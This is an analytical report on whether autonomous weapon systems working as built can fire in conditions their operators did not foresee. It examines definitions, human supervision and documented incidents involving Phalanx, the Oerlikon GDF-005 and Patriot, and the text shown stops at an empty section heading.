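# Can autonomous weapons fire in conditions their operators did not foresee? The evidence on their reliability

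## Autonomous weapons, specified conditions and reliability

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. Each weapon's specified conditions are set beforehand. They include what a target looks like to the sensors, and the surroundings, settings and running times for which the designers built and tested the weapon. War keeps producing situations outside these conditions. The question is whether a weapon that works exactly as built can fire in such a situation at something its operators would never have chosen and, if so, how often this has happened and what human control could do about it.

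In a hypothetical case, a crew launches a loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until its sensors find a target. It searches for the radio signal of a particular model of air-defence radar, and that morning's intelligence says that only the enemy has such radars on the stretch of coast where it is sent. While it is in the air, an allied battalion whose government bought the same model drives into the area and switches its radar on. The munition detects the signal, matches it to the stored pattern, dives and destroys the allied radar. The sensor, software and fuse have all worked correctly, but the assumption that any such radar on that coast was hostile stopped being true after launch. Israel's Harpy is a real weapon of this kind, and has been able to find and destroy radars on its own since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s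 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

Most of the debate starts from the definition in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. The definition includes weapons whose operator watches and can override them, which the directive calls operator-supervised. It also includes simple rule-based devices.

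The important word is "select". Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A weapon that will attack any tank of a given model in a given valley is therefore autonomous, however carefully the valley's borders are drawn. Government experts at a UN session in September 2026 recorded much the same understanding, that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people name only a class of targets and the system picks the objects within it. Cases like the allied radar are possible because a description of a class can fit an object that nobody had in mind.

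The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear in use. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones are then allowed to hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and the swarm, though semi-autonomous at launch, is arguably no longer so.

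Other definitions differ on borderline cases. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts any weapon with "autonomy in its critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets, and uses the landmine as an illustration. The Pentagon's wording would fit a mine too, but the directive exempts mines from its rules. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text adds the requirement that the weapon be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) object that this requirement barely narrows the definition, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. They also object to the word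 "can" in the Pentagon's version, because a strict reading would exclude a broken weapon, and propose adding "if properly functioning".

The US directive may change. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported in June that the president had ordered an update, and Just Security gave the deadline as 90 days. In November, Lundgren and Wood still treated the 2023 wording as the model of the standard view.

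### Who can stop the shot

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre's 2016 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sorts autonomous systems by what a person can do while the system is running.

In a "human in the loop" arrangement, the machine stops after each step and needs a person's approval to continue. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, and the company has marketed it as needing only a supervising operator. Yet according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator makes the final call on every attack. The category here depends on the user's rules rather than the hardware. Approval can also come some time before impact. The directive treats a homing missile that finds its target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that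 the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. If something else is in view, the missile may hit an object that nobody approved as a target.

A supervised autonomous weapon, by contrast, keeps selecting targets and firing unless its operator stops it, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that defends warships against missiles at close range, can operate this way. According to the ICRC, meaningful supervision requires that the operator know what is going on, have enough time to intervene, and have a working link or physical control with which to do so.

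When a weapon operates with the "human out of the loop", nobody can intervene, usually because the weapon has no communications link. The Harpy is in this category, and Russia's V2U drone appears to be too. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U in 2025 as choosing and attacking targets with no operator involved.

The ICRC cites a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 154 weapons with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. In 2019, the ICRC reported that a person supervised almost all of those in real time. They attacked objects and vehicles, mostly at sea or around military bases, and crews generally switched the autonomous mode on for limited periods. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that US targeting guidance revised in April 2026 describes an expected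 move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how often a system does what its designers intended under stated conditions. Predictability is how well its operators can tell in advance what it will do where they are using it. A system can have one without the other.

Suppose two weapons are each used 100 times. Weapon A attacks the wrong object once, and nobody, including the manufacturer, can predict when. Weapon B attacks the wrong object ten times, but only in fog, and its crew knows this. Although A makes a tenth as many errors, B's crew can avoid all of B's errors by switching the weapon off in fog, which leaves them with 90 correct engagements and ten occasions without a weapon. A's crew has no such rule. As far as they can tell, every use carries the same 1% risk,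 and if errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack in 100 uses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The percentages also hold only for a particular mix of conditions. On a coast with fog on half the days, B would score only 50 in 100, though its crew could at least see why. A's rare error presumably has a cause as well, perhaps low sun on a certain make of lorry. In a town full of those lorries, A's score of 99 may fall sharply without warning. A high score in one place is weak evidence of reliability in another unless someone knows what the errors depend on.

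The ICRC further divides predictability into knowing the process by which a weapon works and knowing the outcome of using it. An anti-personnel mine may go off every time something above a certain weight presses on it. Such a mine is highly reliable and its process is easy to understand, but the person who lays it does not know who will step on it or when. Similarly, the crew of the anti-radar munition may know precisely which signal will trigger it but not which radar it will attack, where, or who will be nearby. On this account, every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to a degree, because its surroundings trigger the attack.

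### Four routes to an unintended engagement

An "unintended engagement", in the directive's terms, is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. It can happen in at least four ways.

The simplest kind of failure is a malfunction, in which a part or a program fails to do what its design requires. Software makes some malfunctions almost certain. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous checking has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even at those lower rates it would have about 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless.

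A weapon can also encounter a situation outside its specified conditions. Every component then works as designed, but the design does not fit the situation. Examples are the allied radar on the coast and a tank formation that has dispersed by the time the drones arrive.

The crew may also enter the wrong settings, leave a mode switched on or misread a display. The enemy may put out decoys, send false signals or use what Scharre calls behavioural hacking, which exploits a weapon's known responses. Predictability therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit, because an enemy can learn the responses that the crew can foresee.

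Strictly speaking, the question of whether a weapon working as built can fire in unforeseen conditions concerns only situations outside the specified conditions. It excludes malfunctions, because a malfunctioning weapon is not working as built, and wrong settings, which are ordinary human mistakes. Real incidents seldom fit only one of these categories. Scharre recounts how eight F-22 fighters, on the aircraft's first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computers as they crossed the International Date Line. Everyone knew about the date line, but no test had revealed what the software would do there. One investigator could correctly record the failure as a coding error, and another as a condition outside the tested range. Deception also blurs the categories, because a good decoy is a situation outside the specified conditions that someone has created on purpose.

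The Pentagon does not separate these routes in its definition of "failure", which includes malfunctions, human error, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". That makes sense for a safety policy, because the harm to victims is the same whatever the cause, but it is less helpful for deciding what to fix. Better parts and cleaner code reduce malfunctions, but they would not have helped the allied battalion.

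### Effective control and damage potential

Scharre holds that an operator's effective control over an autonomous system comes from being able to predict accurately how it will behave in its environment, including the conditions under which it will fail, and to correct it when it departs from what the operator intended. An operator who can predict well can keep the weapon away from situations it handles badly, as B's crew does with fog. An operator who can correct quickly can limit the harm when a prediction is wrong. Each ability partly makes up for a lack of the other, and weapons whose operators have neither ability are the most worrying.

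Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do before a person is able to correct it. This grows with the hazard of the task and its surroundings, and with the time between the start of the failure and the correction. For weapons, he adds the rate of fire, the amount of ammunition and the distance the weapon can cover. He gives no formula, but a rough calculation shows how these factors combine. If a gun can attack a new target every five seconds, and its operator needs 30 seconds to notice a failure, understand it and press stop, the gun can make six wrong attacks. If nobody can reach the gun, it can continue until the magazine is empty. A single-use munition such as the Harpy can make only one wrong attack, however long it flies unwatched. In that respect, an unsupervised Harpy can be less dangerous than a fast gun with an attentive supervisor, so the control arrangement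 alone is a poor guide to the danger.

That reassurance doesn't hold when many copies of a weapon are in use. Identical weapons share software and assumptions, so conditions that cause one to fail are likely to cause the others to fail, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Twenty munitions launched at that coast would all have treated the allied battalion's radars as targets. Scharre therefore asks militaries to count the total damage that all weapons of one type operating at the same time could do.

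### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that a sound weapon can fire wrongly rests on four premises.

1. Situations in war are open-ended, so no list that people draw up beforehand covers them all.
2. The specification of a weapon is finite: it describes some targets, some surroundings and some exceptions, and then it stops.
3. The weapon acts on the specification. Its software has no access to what the operators would have wanted in a case they never considered.
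4. People may be unable to step in before the weapon fires.

A weapon can therefore attack something its operators did not mean to attack, even when nothing malfunctions. Because war is open-ended and the specification is finite, the specification will always have gaps. Scharre contrasts the weapon, which acts on its specification, with people, who can set their instructions aside when these plainly do not suit the situation. A soldier who saw an allied flag on the radar truck, for example, would call off the attack.

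The four premises omit a step. An unforeseen situation leads to a wrong shot only if it happens to meet the conditions for firing, and a weapon might instead hold its fire whenever something looks unfamiliar. Similarly, the directive requires a system that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commanders intended to break off or seek the operator's input. But the software can detect only the departures that someone has written or trained a check for, and the allied radar looked entirely familiar.

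The conclusion is only that an autonomous weapon can fire in conditions its operators did not foresee, with no estimate of how often. It applies both to a gun that runs for a few minutes on an empty sea and to a drone that searches a town for an afternoon, though the frequency could differ enormously between them. Anyone who thinks a particular weapon is safe has to hold that one of the premises is always or nearly always false for it. They might hold, for example, that the conditions it will meet are few enough to list, or that its operator has time to stop it.

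## Automatic guns: Phalanx on warships and the Oerlikon accident in South Africa

Of all autonomous weapons, a gun that defends a warship against missiles should be the one whose operating conditions are easiest to list in advance. The sea around the ship is mostly empty, the missiles come in fast and nearly straight, and the crew can stay close to the controls. The best-documented gun of this kind is the American Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon on a turret that carries its own radars. It entered service in 1980, and by early 2007 some 22 navies had about 900 of them, according to the naval-weapons reference site NavWeaps.

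### How Phalanx picks a target

A single Phalanx mounting carries out every step of an engagement, from the first radar search to the decision to stop shooting, and in automatic mode it does so without waiting for an operator.

Phalanx's search radar sweeps the sky and filters out echoes that are not moving. A computer then evaluates and ranks the moving objects, and a second radar tracks the top-ranked one closely enough to aim the gun. The gun fires, and the system checks whether the target is still there, then either continues firing or moves on to the next. In the version the Navy introduced in 1988, the system ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 metres and engages them at about 3,600 metres.

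The most important step here, evaluating the target, is simple. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), the control system checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects heading for the ship at a speed between a lower and an upper limit, both of which the crew can adjust by hand. If several objects qualify, guns of this type generally engage the one that will arrive soonest.

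The sequence leaves people out because a crew that had to look at each track, discuss it and press a button would often be too late. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers those 9,100 metres in about 30 seconds and the last 3,600 in 12. According to NavWeaps, the bullets have a maximum effective range of 1,490 metres, which such a missile crosses in five seconds.

All three tests concern a target's motion rather than its identity. Larger air-defence systems often carry identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but Boulanin and Verbruggen note that it is uncommon on close-in guns. IFF would only partly help because it cannot confirm an enemy. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile, but it may also be an airliner or an ally with a broken radio. Crews of air-defence systems can also enter the flight paths of civilian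 and friendly aircraft to mark out zones where it is safe to shoot. Without such a zone, a friendly jet flying fast and straight at the ship produces much the same kind of track as a missile. The tests work because friendly aircraft seldom fly that way.

The tests also do not cover what is behind the target. A bullet that misses keeps going, and NavWeaps puts the gun's maximum range at about 5,500 metres, nearly four times its effective range.

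The Navy's early trials mainly tested whether the gun could hit missiles. In 1975, crews fired several kinds of missile at an old destroyer with a prototype on board, and the gun destroyed all of them before they reached the ship. Trials in 1977 added heavy radar jamming, and the gun still picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands. These were demanding tests of the job the gun was built for, but they did not include a friendly warship launching decoys a few miles away.

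### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri

That situation arose on 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War. The battleship USS Missouri was shelling the coast of occupied Kuwait to trick Iraqi troops into expecting a landing from the sea. The frigate USS Jarrett was supporting Missouri and had its Phalanx in automatic mode. During a missile alarm, Missouri's crew launched chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that draw radar-guided missiles away from a ship. Jarrett's Phalanx fired a burst at the chaff, and some of the rounds hit Missouri.

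*TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a Department of Defense study of depleted uranium in the war, gives the fullest official description. Missouri's former executive officer, the second in command, estimated that four rounds struck the ship. Three left dents, and the fourth went through thin metal and a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt. Jarrett was two to three miles away, much too far for its gun to hit a missile reliably but close enough for its bullets to reach Missouri. That distance fits the department's remark that the rounds had lost most of their energy.

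Accounts disagree about which alarm led to the burst. The Department of Defense places it during a real attack, in which Iraqi forces fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles from the shore and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot one down. *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, a War Zone article about film shot inside the battleship, reports that the Silkworms came shortly before five in the morning and that Jarrett's gun did not fire at them because they were out of its range. It places the burst that afternoon, after Gloucester had left, when there was no missile in the air. In its account, the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up, mistook it for a missile launch and warned the other ships. Missouri's crew launched chaff, the cloud settled between the two American ships,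 and Jarrett's gun locked on to it.

The Navy's histories do not settle the matter. Cox (2021), writing as the Navy's director of history in *H059.1 Desert Storm Part 2 (February 1991)*, describes the morning attack in some detail but leaves out Jarrett. So does the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Missouri III (BB-63)*, which dates the bombardment that provoked the Silkworm attack to 23 February. The Department of Defense drew its version from a 1998 interview with the executive officer and a Pentagon press release of August 1991. Its summary is one paragraph in a study about uranium exposure, where the exact time hardly mattered, and it could easily have merged two alarms on the same day. The film partly supports The War Zone. It shows the crew putting on gas masks in a second alarm and then hearing that there was no reported missile activity. But it was shot in a compartment deep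 inside Missouri, so it cannot show when Jarrett's gun fired. The two-alarm version is more specific and somewhat more plausible, though the official record contradicts it.

In both versions, the gun was in automatic mode and fired at chaff. The reason is less obvious than most retellings suggest. Chaff drifts with the wind, so a rule to ignore slow objects should have excluded it. The crew may have set the lower speed limit very low, the radar may have derived a false speed from the cloud as it spread and changed shape, or something in the gun may have been broken. The Defense Department wrote that "for some reason" the gun "malfunctioned", but it named no faulty part or program.

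Each explanation matches a different one of the four routes to an unintended engagement. A low speed limit would be a wrong setting, a misread cloud would be a situation outside the specified conditions, and a broken part would be a malfunction. The misread cloud looks most likely, because the chaff is the one unusual thing that everybody reports and nobody has identified a fault. This is still a judgement, and people who cite Jarrett as a clear case of a sound weapon misfiring are claiming more than the official account supports.

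The gap in the rules is easier to establish than the reason for the lock-on. The rules had no condition about friendly ships beyond the target. If a real missile had flown through the same part of the sky towards Jarrett, the gun would have been right to fire and all three tests would have given the correct result, but the bullets that missed would still have flown on towards Missouri. The later land version, which the US Army sent to Iraq in 2005 to shoot down mortar rounds, partly addresses this problem with different ammunition. According to NavWeaps, it fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in flight, to reduce the risk to civilians and friendly troops, while the naval gun fires solid metal rounds. The change makes firing less dangerous to people beyond the target, whether or not the gun has chosen the right target, but it does not make the gun better at choosing.

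### The A-6 shot down by the Yugiri

On 4 June 1996, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 Intruder during an exercise in the Pacific, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The A-6 was towing a target for the ship's gunners to practise on with live ammunition. According to *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* (Newdick, 2021), the crew were supposed to identify the aircraft first, then find the target behind it and shoot at that. The A-6's engines caught fire, the controls failed, and the two men on board ejected. A boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes, and neither was badly hurt.

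Accounts differ on how far the target trailed behind the aircraft. American officials put the distance at about 2.5 miles, but a Japanese defence official said the cable was only 100 metres long. The A-6 was flying at 340 knots, or about 175 metres per second. By the American figure, the target was more than 20 seconds behind it, which would have given the crew time to let the aircraft pass before firing. By the Japanese figure, the gap was about half a second, so almost any burst at the target would have endangered the pilots.

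Early reports blamed a mechanical failure in the gun. Newdick writes that the cause later turned out to be human error, which groups the case with wrong settings and misread displays rather than with machines operating in unforeseen conditions. Some accounts go further and say the gun was under manual control, but Newdick does not specify the mode. If a person aimed the gun at the A-6 or ordered it to fire too early, the accident is not evidence about automatic target selection. If the crew switched the gun to automatic and expected it to prefer the target, they had misunderstood its rules. The aircraft was ahead of the target on the same path, so a gun that ranks objects by how soon they will arrive would be expected to pick the aircraft.

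On either reading, the exercise planners controlled the conditions, the day was clear and no enemy was present. They knew that a friendly aircraft would fly close to a live gun that could not recognise it, and they relied on a person's timing to keep the aircraft safe. Later versions of Phalanx carry an infrared camera aligned with the barrels, so a crew member can check the identity of what the gun is pointing at if there is time.

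### USS Stark and the cost of not firing

Keeping such guns switched off unless an attack is certain, as the cases so far could suggest, can also put crews at risk. The crew of the frigate USS Stark did roughly that in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987, and an Iraqi aircraft killed 37 of them.

The Iran-Iraq War was then in its seventh year, and the United States was on fairly good terms with Iraq. Iraqi jets flew over American warships every day. In the previous nine months they had flown some 330 missions like that night's and had hit 40 ships, none of them American. An analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute reconstructs the evening. The crew knew about the aircraft from about eight o'clock. At 9:02 p.m. they learned it would pass within four nautical miles, and they detected its radar locking on to them. A minute later, an operator asked permission to send a radio warning, and the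 officer in charge replied, "No, wait." At 9:05, the jet turned towards the ship, and nobody in the control room noticed. It launched its first Exocet missile at 9:07, from 22.5 nautical miles away, and a second about a minute later. The crew did not send their warnings or switch the Phalanx from off to standby until about 9:08. The first missile struck at 9:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later.

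On standby, the gun searched for targets but could not fire by itself, and nothing indicates that it detected the missiles. According to the U.S. Naval Institute analysis, it might have stopped both if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship side-on to the attack. That is uncertain because the missiles came from nearly ahead, close to the edge of the gun's field of fire and possibly along its blind zone. The gun was also overdue for a calibration check, although there is no evidence that it was out of order. Even with the gun on automatic, somebody would have had to recognise the threat early enough to turn the ship.

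That night, the operator of one of the ship's sensors had switched off its audible warning of incoming missiles because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him from other work. Frequent false alarms can therefore lead to a missed attack, because people stop listening to them. Crews would presumably keep a gun on standby more of the time if it had a reputation for firing at chaff.

The four routes are all ways of attacking something by mistake, so none of them fits Stark, where the error was in not attacking. Any setting that makes one of these errors rarer tends to make the other more common. As a crude calculation, suppose automatic mode would have saved all 37 men, and that each mistaken engagement kills the two crew members of a jet like the A-6. Automatic mode would then save more lives than it took as long as it caused no more than 18 such mistakes for every Stark it prevented.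 If the aircraft were an airliner with 300 people on board, a single mistake would kill more people than eight attacks like the one on Stark.

Switching Phalanx on is probably the better choice when an attack is plausible, because its range is short. On the night of the attack, the Stark's crew expected the Iraqi jet to pass four nautical miles (7.4 kilometres) away. The 1988 version of the gun engages at about half that distance, so an automatic Phalanx of that type would not have fired at the jet if it had flown as they expected. This reasoning does not apply to missiles with a much longer range on a ship near a civilian air route.

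### The Oerlikon gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla, an Oerlikon GDF-005 anti-aircraft gun fired out of control, killing nine soldiers and, by the usual count, injuring 14. It is the deadliest accident that people regularly cite in debates about autonomous weapons. The GDF-005 has twin 35 mm barrels. In automatic mode, a separate fire-control unit with a radar aims the gun directly, and the gun can reload itself.

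Some early press reports suggested a possible computer fault, and headlines called the weapon a robot cannon. An army spokesman said at the time that the gun seemed to have jammed before it fired, and that he assumed a mechanical problem. The military inquiry, whose findings became public in early 2008, also blamed a mechanical failure, reportedly a small broken pin. An engineer who had worked on upgrades of the army's anti-aircraft guns doubted a purely mechanical cause. He told reporters that he had seen one of the guns swing out of control several times during trials in the 1990s. Most public information about the inquiry comes from press reports, which do not establish how the failure came about or who should have caught it.

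The Lohatla accident is weak evidence about autonomy, partly because it was a malfunction, according to the inquiry. Even if the inquiry was wrong and a program was at fault, the evidence would still be weak, because nothing in the accounts indicates that the gun's radar found the soldiers, matched them to a description of a target and selected them. The barrels appear to have swung the wrong way while the gun was firing, and the soldiers were standing in their path. Any power-driven gun can do that, including one that a person aims by remote control. A program that drives a motor the wrong way has failed differently from one that picks the wrong target, although press reports can easily describe both as a software fault.

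The Lohatla accident is evidence of how much harm a fast gun can do before anyone stops it. The victims were near the gun, it was loaded with explosive shells, and the people who might have stopped it were in danger themselves.

### Accidents without a denominator

These cases include one probable example of a gun in working order firing outside its specified conditions, and no deaths from that cause. Whether that is a good record depends on how often such guns have been in automatic mode, and there seems to be no public count. The available figures measure other things. Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air-defence systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries. This shows that the weapons are common, but not how often crews let them fire automatically. NavWeaps reports that manufacturers had made more than 3 million rounds for Phalanx by 2007. At 3,000 rounds a minute, that is only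 about 17 hours of firing for all the guns in the world combined, and crews presumably used much of the ammunition in tests and practice.

One accident is compatible with very different accident rates if the number of hours the guns spent in automatic mode near friendly ships is unknown. If the world's Phalanx guns had spent 1,000 such hours, the Jarrett burst would suggest a rate of about one in 1,000 hours, and if they had spent 100,000, a rate a hundred times lower. Hours on an empty ocean should hardly count, because there is nobody there to hit by mistake. The number of accidents is also doubtful, because a burst that goes into the sea is less likely to be reported than one that hits a famous battleship, and may be recorded only in the ship's log.

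Cases in which the guns did not fire are also hard to interpret. During the Silkworm attack, Missouri's crew switched the battleship's four Phalanx guns to automatic, and none of them fired. Cox writes that the missile missed Missouri and had already passed its closest point to the ship when the British shot it down. The guns may have correctly held fire because the missile was not going to hit the ship, or the missile may never have come within their range. A count of uneventful uses would need to separate these possibilities from cases in which the guns should have fired but did not.

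## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's main missile system against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Investigations of its accidents provide many of the figures that are missing for the naval guns, including how long one battery had been running when it failed, how many friendly flights took place during the weeks in which Patriots shot down two jets, and how many enemy missiles the crews engaged. Patriot also has a harder job than Phalanx. Its missiles fly tens of kilometres through airspace that friendly aircraft use, so a few tests of speed and heading are not enough. The software has to classify the object it is tracking, and both shootdowns began when it misclassified a friendly jet.

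### From radar echo to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station where the crew works, and eight launchers, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress. About six batteries make up a battalion, whose command post coordinates them and connects them with higher commands.

The crew tells the system which types of object to intercept, such as aircraft, cruise missiles or ballistic missiles. The radar scans the sky, and the software compares what it detects with the characteristics of those types. According to GAO, when an object has the characteristics of a Scud, the ballistic missile that Iraq fired in 1991, the computer predicts where a Scud would be at the next radar look. The radar then processes only echoes from that area, called the range gate. An object that appears inside the gate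 counts as a confirmed Scud, and the system can fire if it is within reach.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode. This description comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s. His main complaint is that automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement other than by halting it.

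Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once someone had authorised Safeguard to start, the computer controlled the battle. That made sense in a nuclear war, in a part of the sky with little else in it. Patriot's engineers adapted the same logic for the lower air, where friendly jets and airliners fly. Hawley calls the result "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. Early Army guidance told crews not to use the mode.

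A Scud ballistic missile flies at about 3,750 miles per hour, or 100 kilometres a minute. The Army upgraded Patriot from 1988 to give it a limited ability to hit such missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it to automatic mode because people could not carry out the steps of an interception fast enough.

### Dhahran and the slow clock

On 25 February 1991, a Scud struck an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97, and no Patriot fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. GAO found that the battery guarding the nearby air base had been running continuously for about 100 hours.

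The cause was a rounding error. Patriot's clock counted the time since the system was last started in whole tenths of a second. To predict where a Scud would be, the computer had to turn that count into seconds, in effect by multiplying it by 0.1. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimal, so the computer stored a slightly shorter number in its 24-bit registers. GAO does not print the stored value, but its figures match a tenth cut off after 23 binary places:

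- The stored tenth was 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608 = 0.0999999046, which is too small by 0.0000000954.
- In 100 hours, the clock counted 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths.
- The total error was 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.34 seconds.

A third of a second matters a great deal when the target covers nearly two kilometres in each second. GAO gives the error and the resulting shift of the range gate for several running times:

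| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After 20 hours, the gate had moved by half its size, and Army officials said the system could no longer track a Scud from then on. After 100 hours, it had moved five times as far. The radar was processing echoes from the wrong part of the sky, so the system never confirmed the Scud and the battery did not engage it.

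GAO's explanation does not mention that the clock error accumulated since start-up could matter only if the program compared a time that carried the error with one that did not. If both times had carried it, it would have cancelled out, leaving only the error from the short interval between two radar looks. The clock ran slow by only about one part in a million, so the remaining error would have made no practical difference.

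The designers had expected a battery to run for "only a few hours" in one place, because crews were supposed to keep moving so that the enemy could not find them. They built Patriot for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. The flaw was harmless under those conditions, since after four hours the clock was wrong by 0.014 seconds, in which time an aircraft at that speed flies about nine metres. In Saudi Arabia the Army parked its batteries beside airfields and ports, left them on, and used them against a target two and a half times as fast. Like the failure of the F-22s' computers at the date line, this failure involved both a coding error and use outside the specified conditions.

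Army officials knew before the attack on 25 February that long running times could shift the gate. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February, the Army office in charge of Patriot received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for so long, but they still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February, they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

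Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The crew needed to know how long the system could run before it had to be restarted. Anyone with the Israeli data could have worked this out, since a 20% shift after eight hours implies a 50% shift after 20 hours, but nobody at the project office did the calculation. The battery's failure was predictable, but the people who could have predicted it were in Alabama, far from the crew in Dhahran who could have restarted the system.

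Patriots in the same war also made the opposite error of firing at false targets. Crews at Dhahran did so on 18 January 1991, and most reports did not identify the targets as false until after the war, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. One wartime Army document recorded a successful Scud interception that day.

### The Tornado shot down on 23 March 2003

Patriots were used in war again during the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, when there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles in the sky. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry.

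Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The classification rules were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available around the world, and the Tornado fit them when it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the rules should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Friendly aircraft had two ways to identify themselves by IFF, and both failed. The Tornado's encrypted system, called Mode 4, probably lost power without the cockpit showing it. Ground crew had tested it successfully before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted system, Mode 1, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it, perhaps because its poor connections made them hard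 to get. The software then treated the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile.

The crew was also in a poor position to notice the mistake. The battery's job was to protect ground troops from missile attack, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace that other units shared. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, which here means that the battery was working on its own, whether or not its weapons could fire by themselves.

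The crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them, and had about a minute to decide. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, they had been trained to engage early and trust the system, and they launched. The inquiry believed that if they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. FlightGlobal gives the distance as 25 kilometres and describes the operators as newly trained. The Ministry of Defence calls them fully trained, but says they had practised against generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms.

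In this account, people fired the missile, so the Tornado shootdown is weaker evidence about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves than many retellings suggest. It is stronger evidence about what happens when a person has a minute to check a machine's classification and no means of checking it. The software worked as designed, and only the aircraft's IFF malfunctioned.

US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the shootdown mainly to the transponder malfunction. Its investigators found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributing factors, alongside the classification rules, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the planning of air routes. The RAF's explanation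 is more convincing, because transponders fail in any large campaign and a defence that shoots down aircraft when that happens is itself flawed.

### An F-16 attacks a Patriot radar

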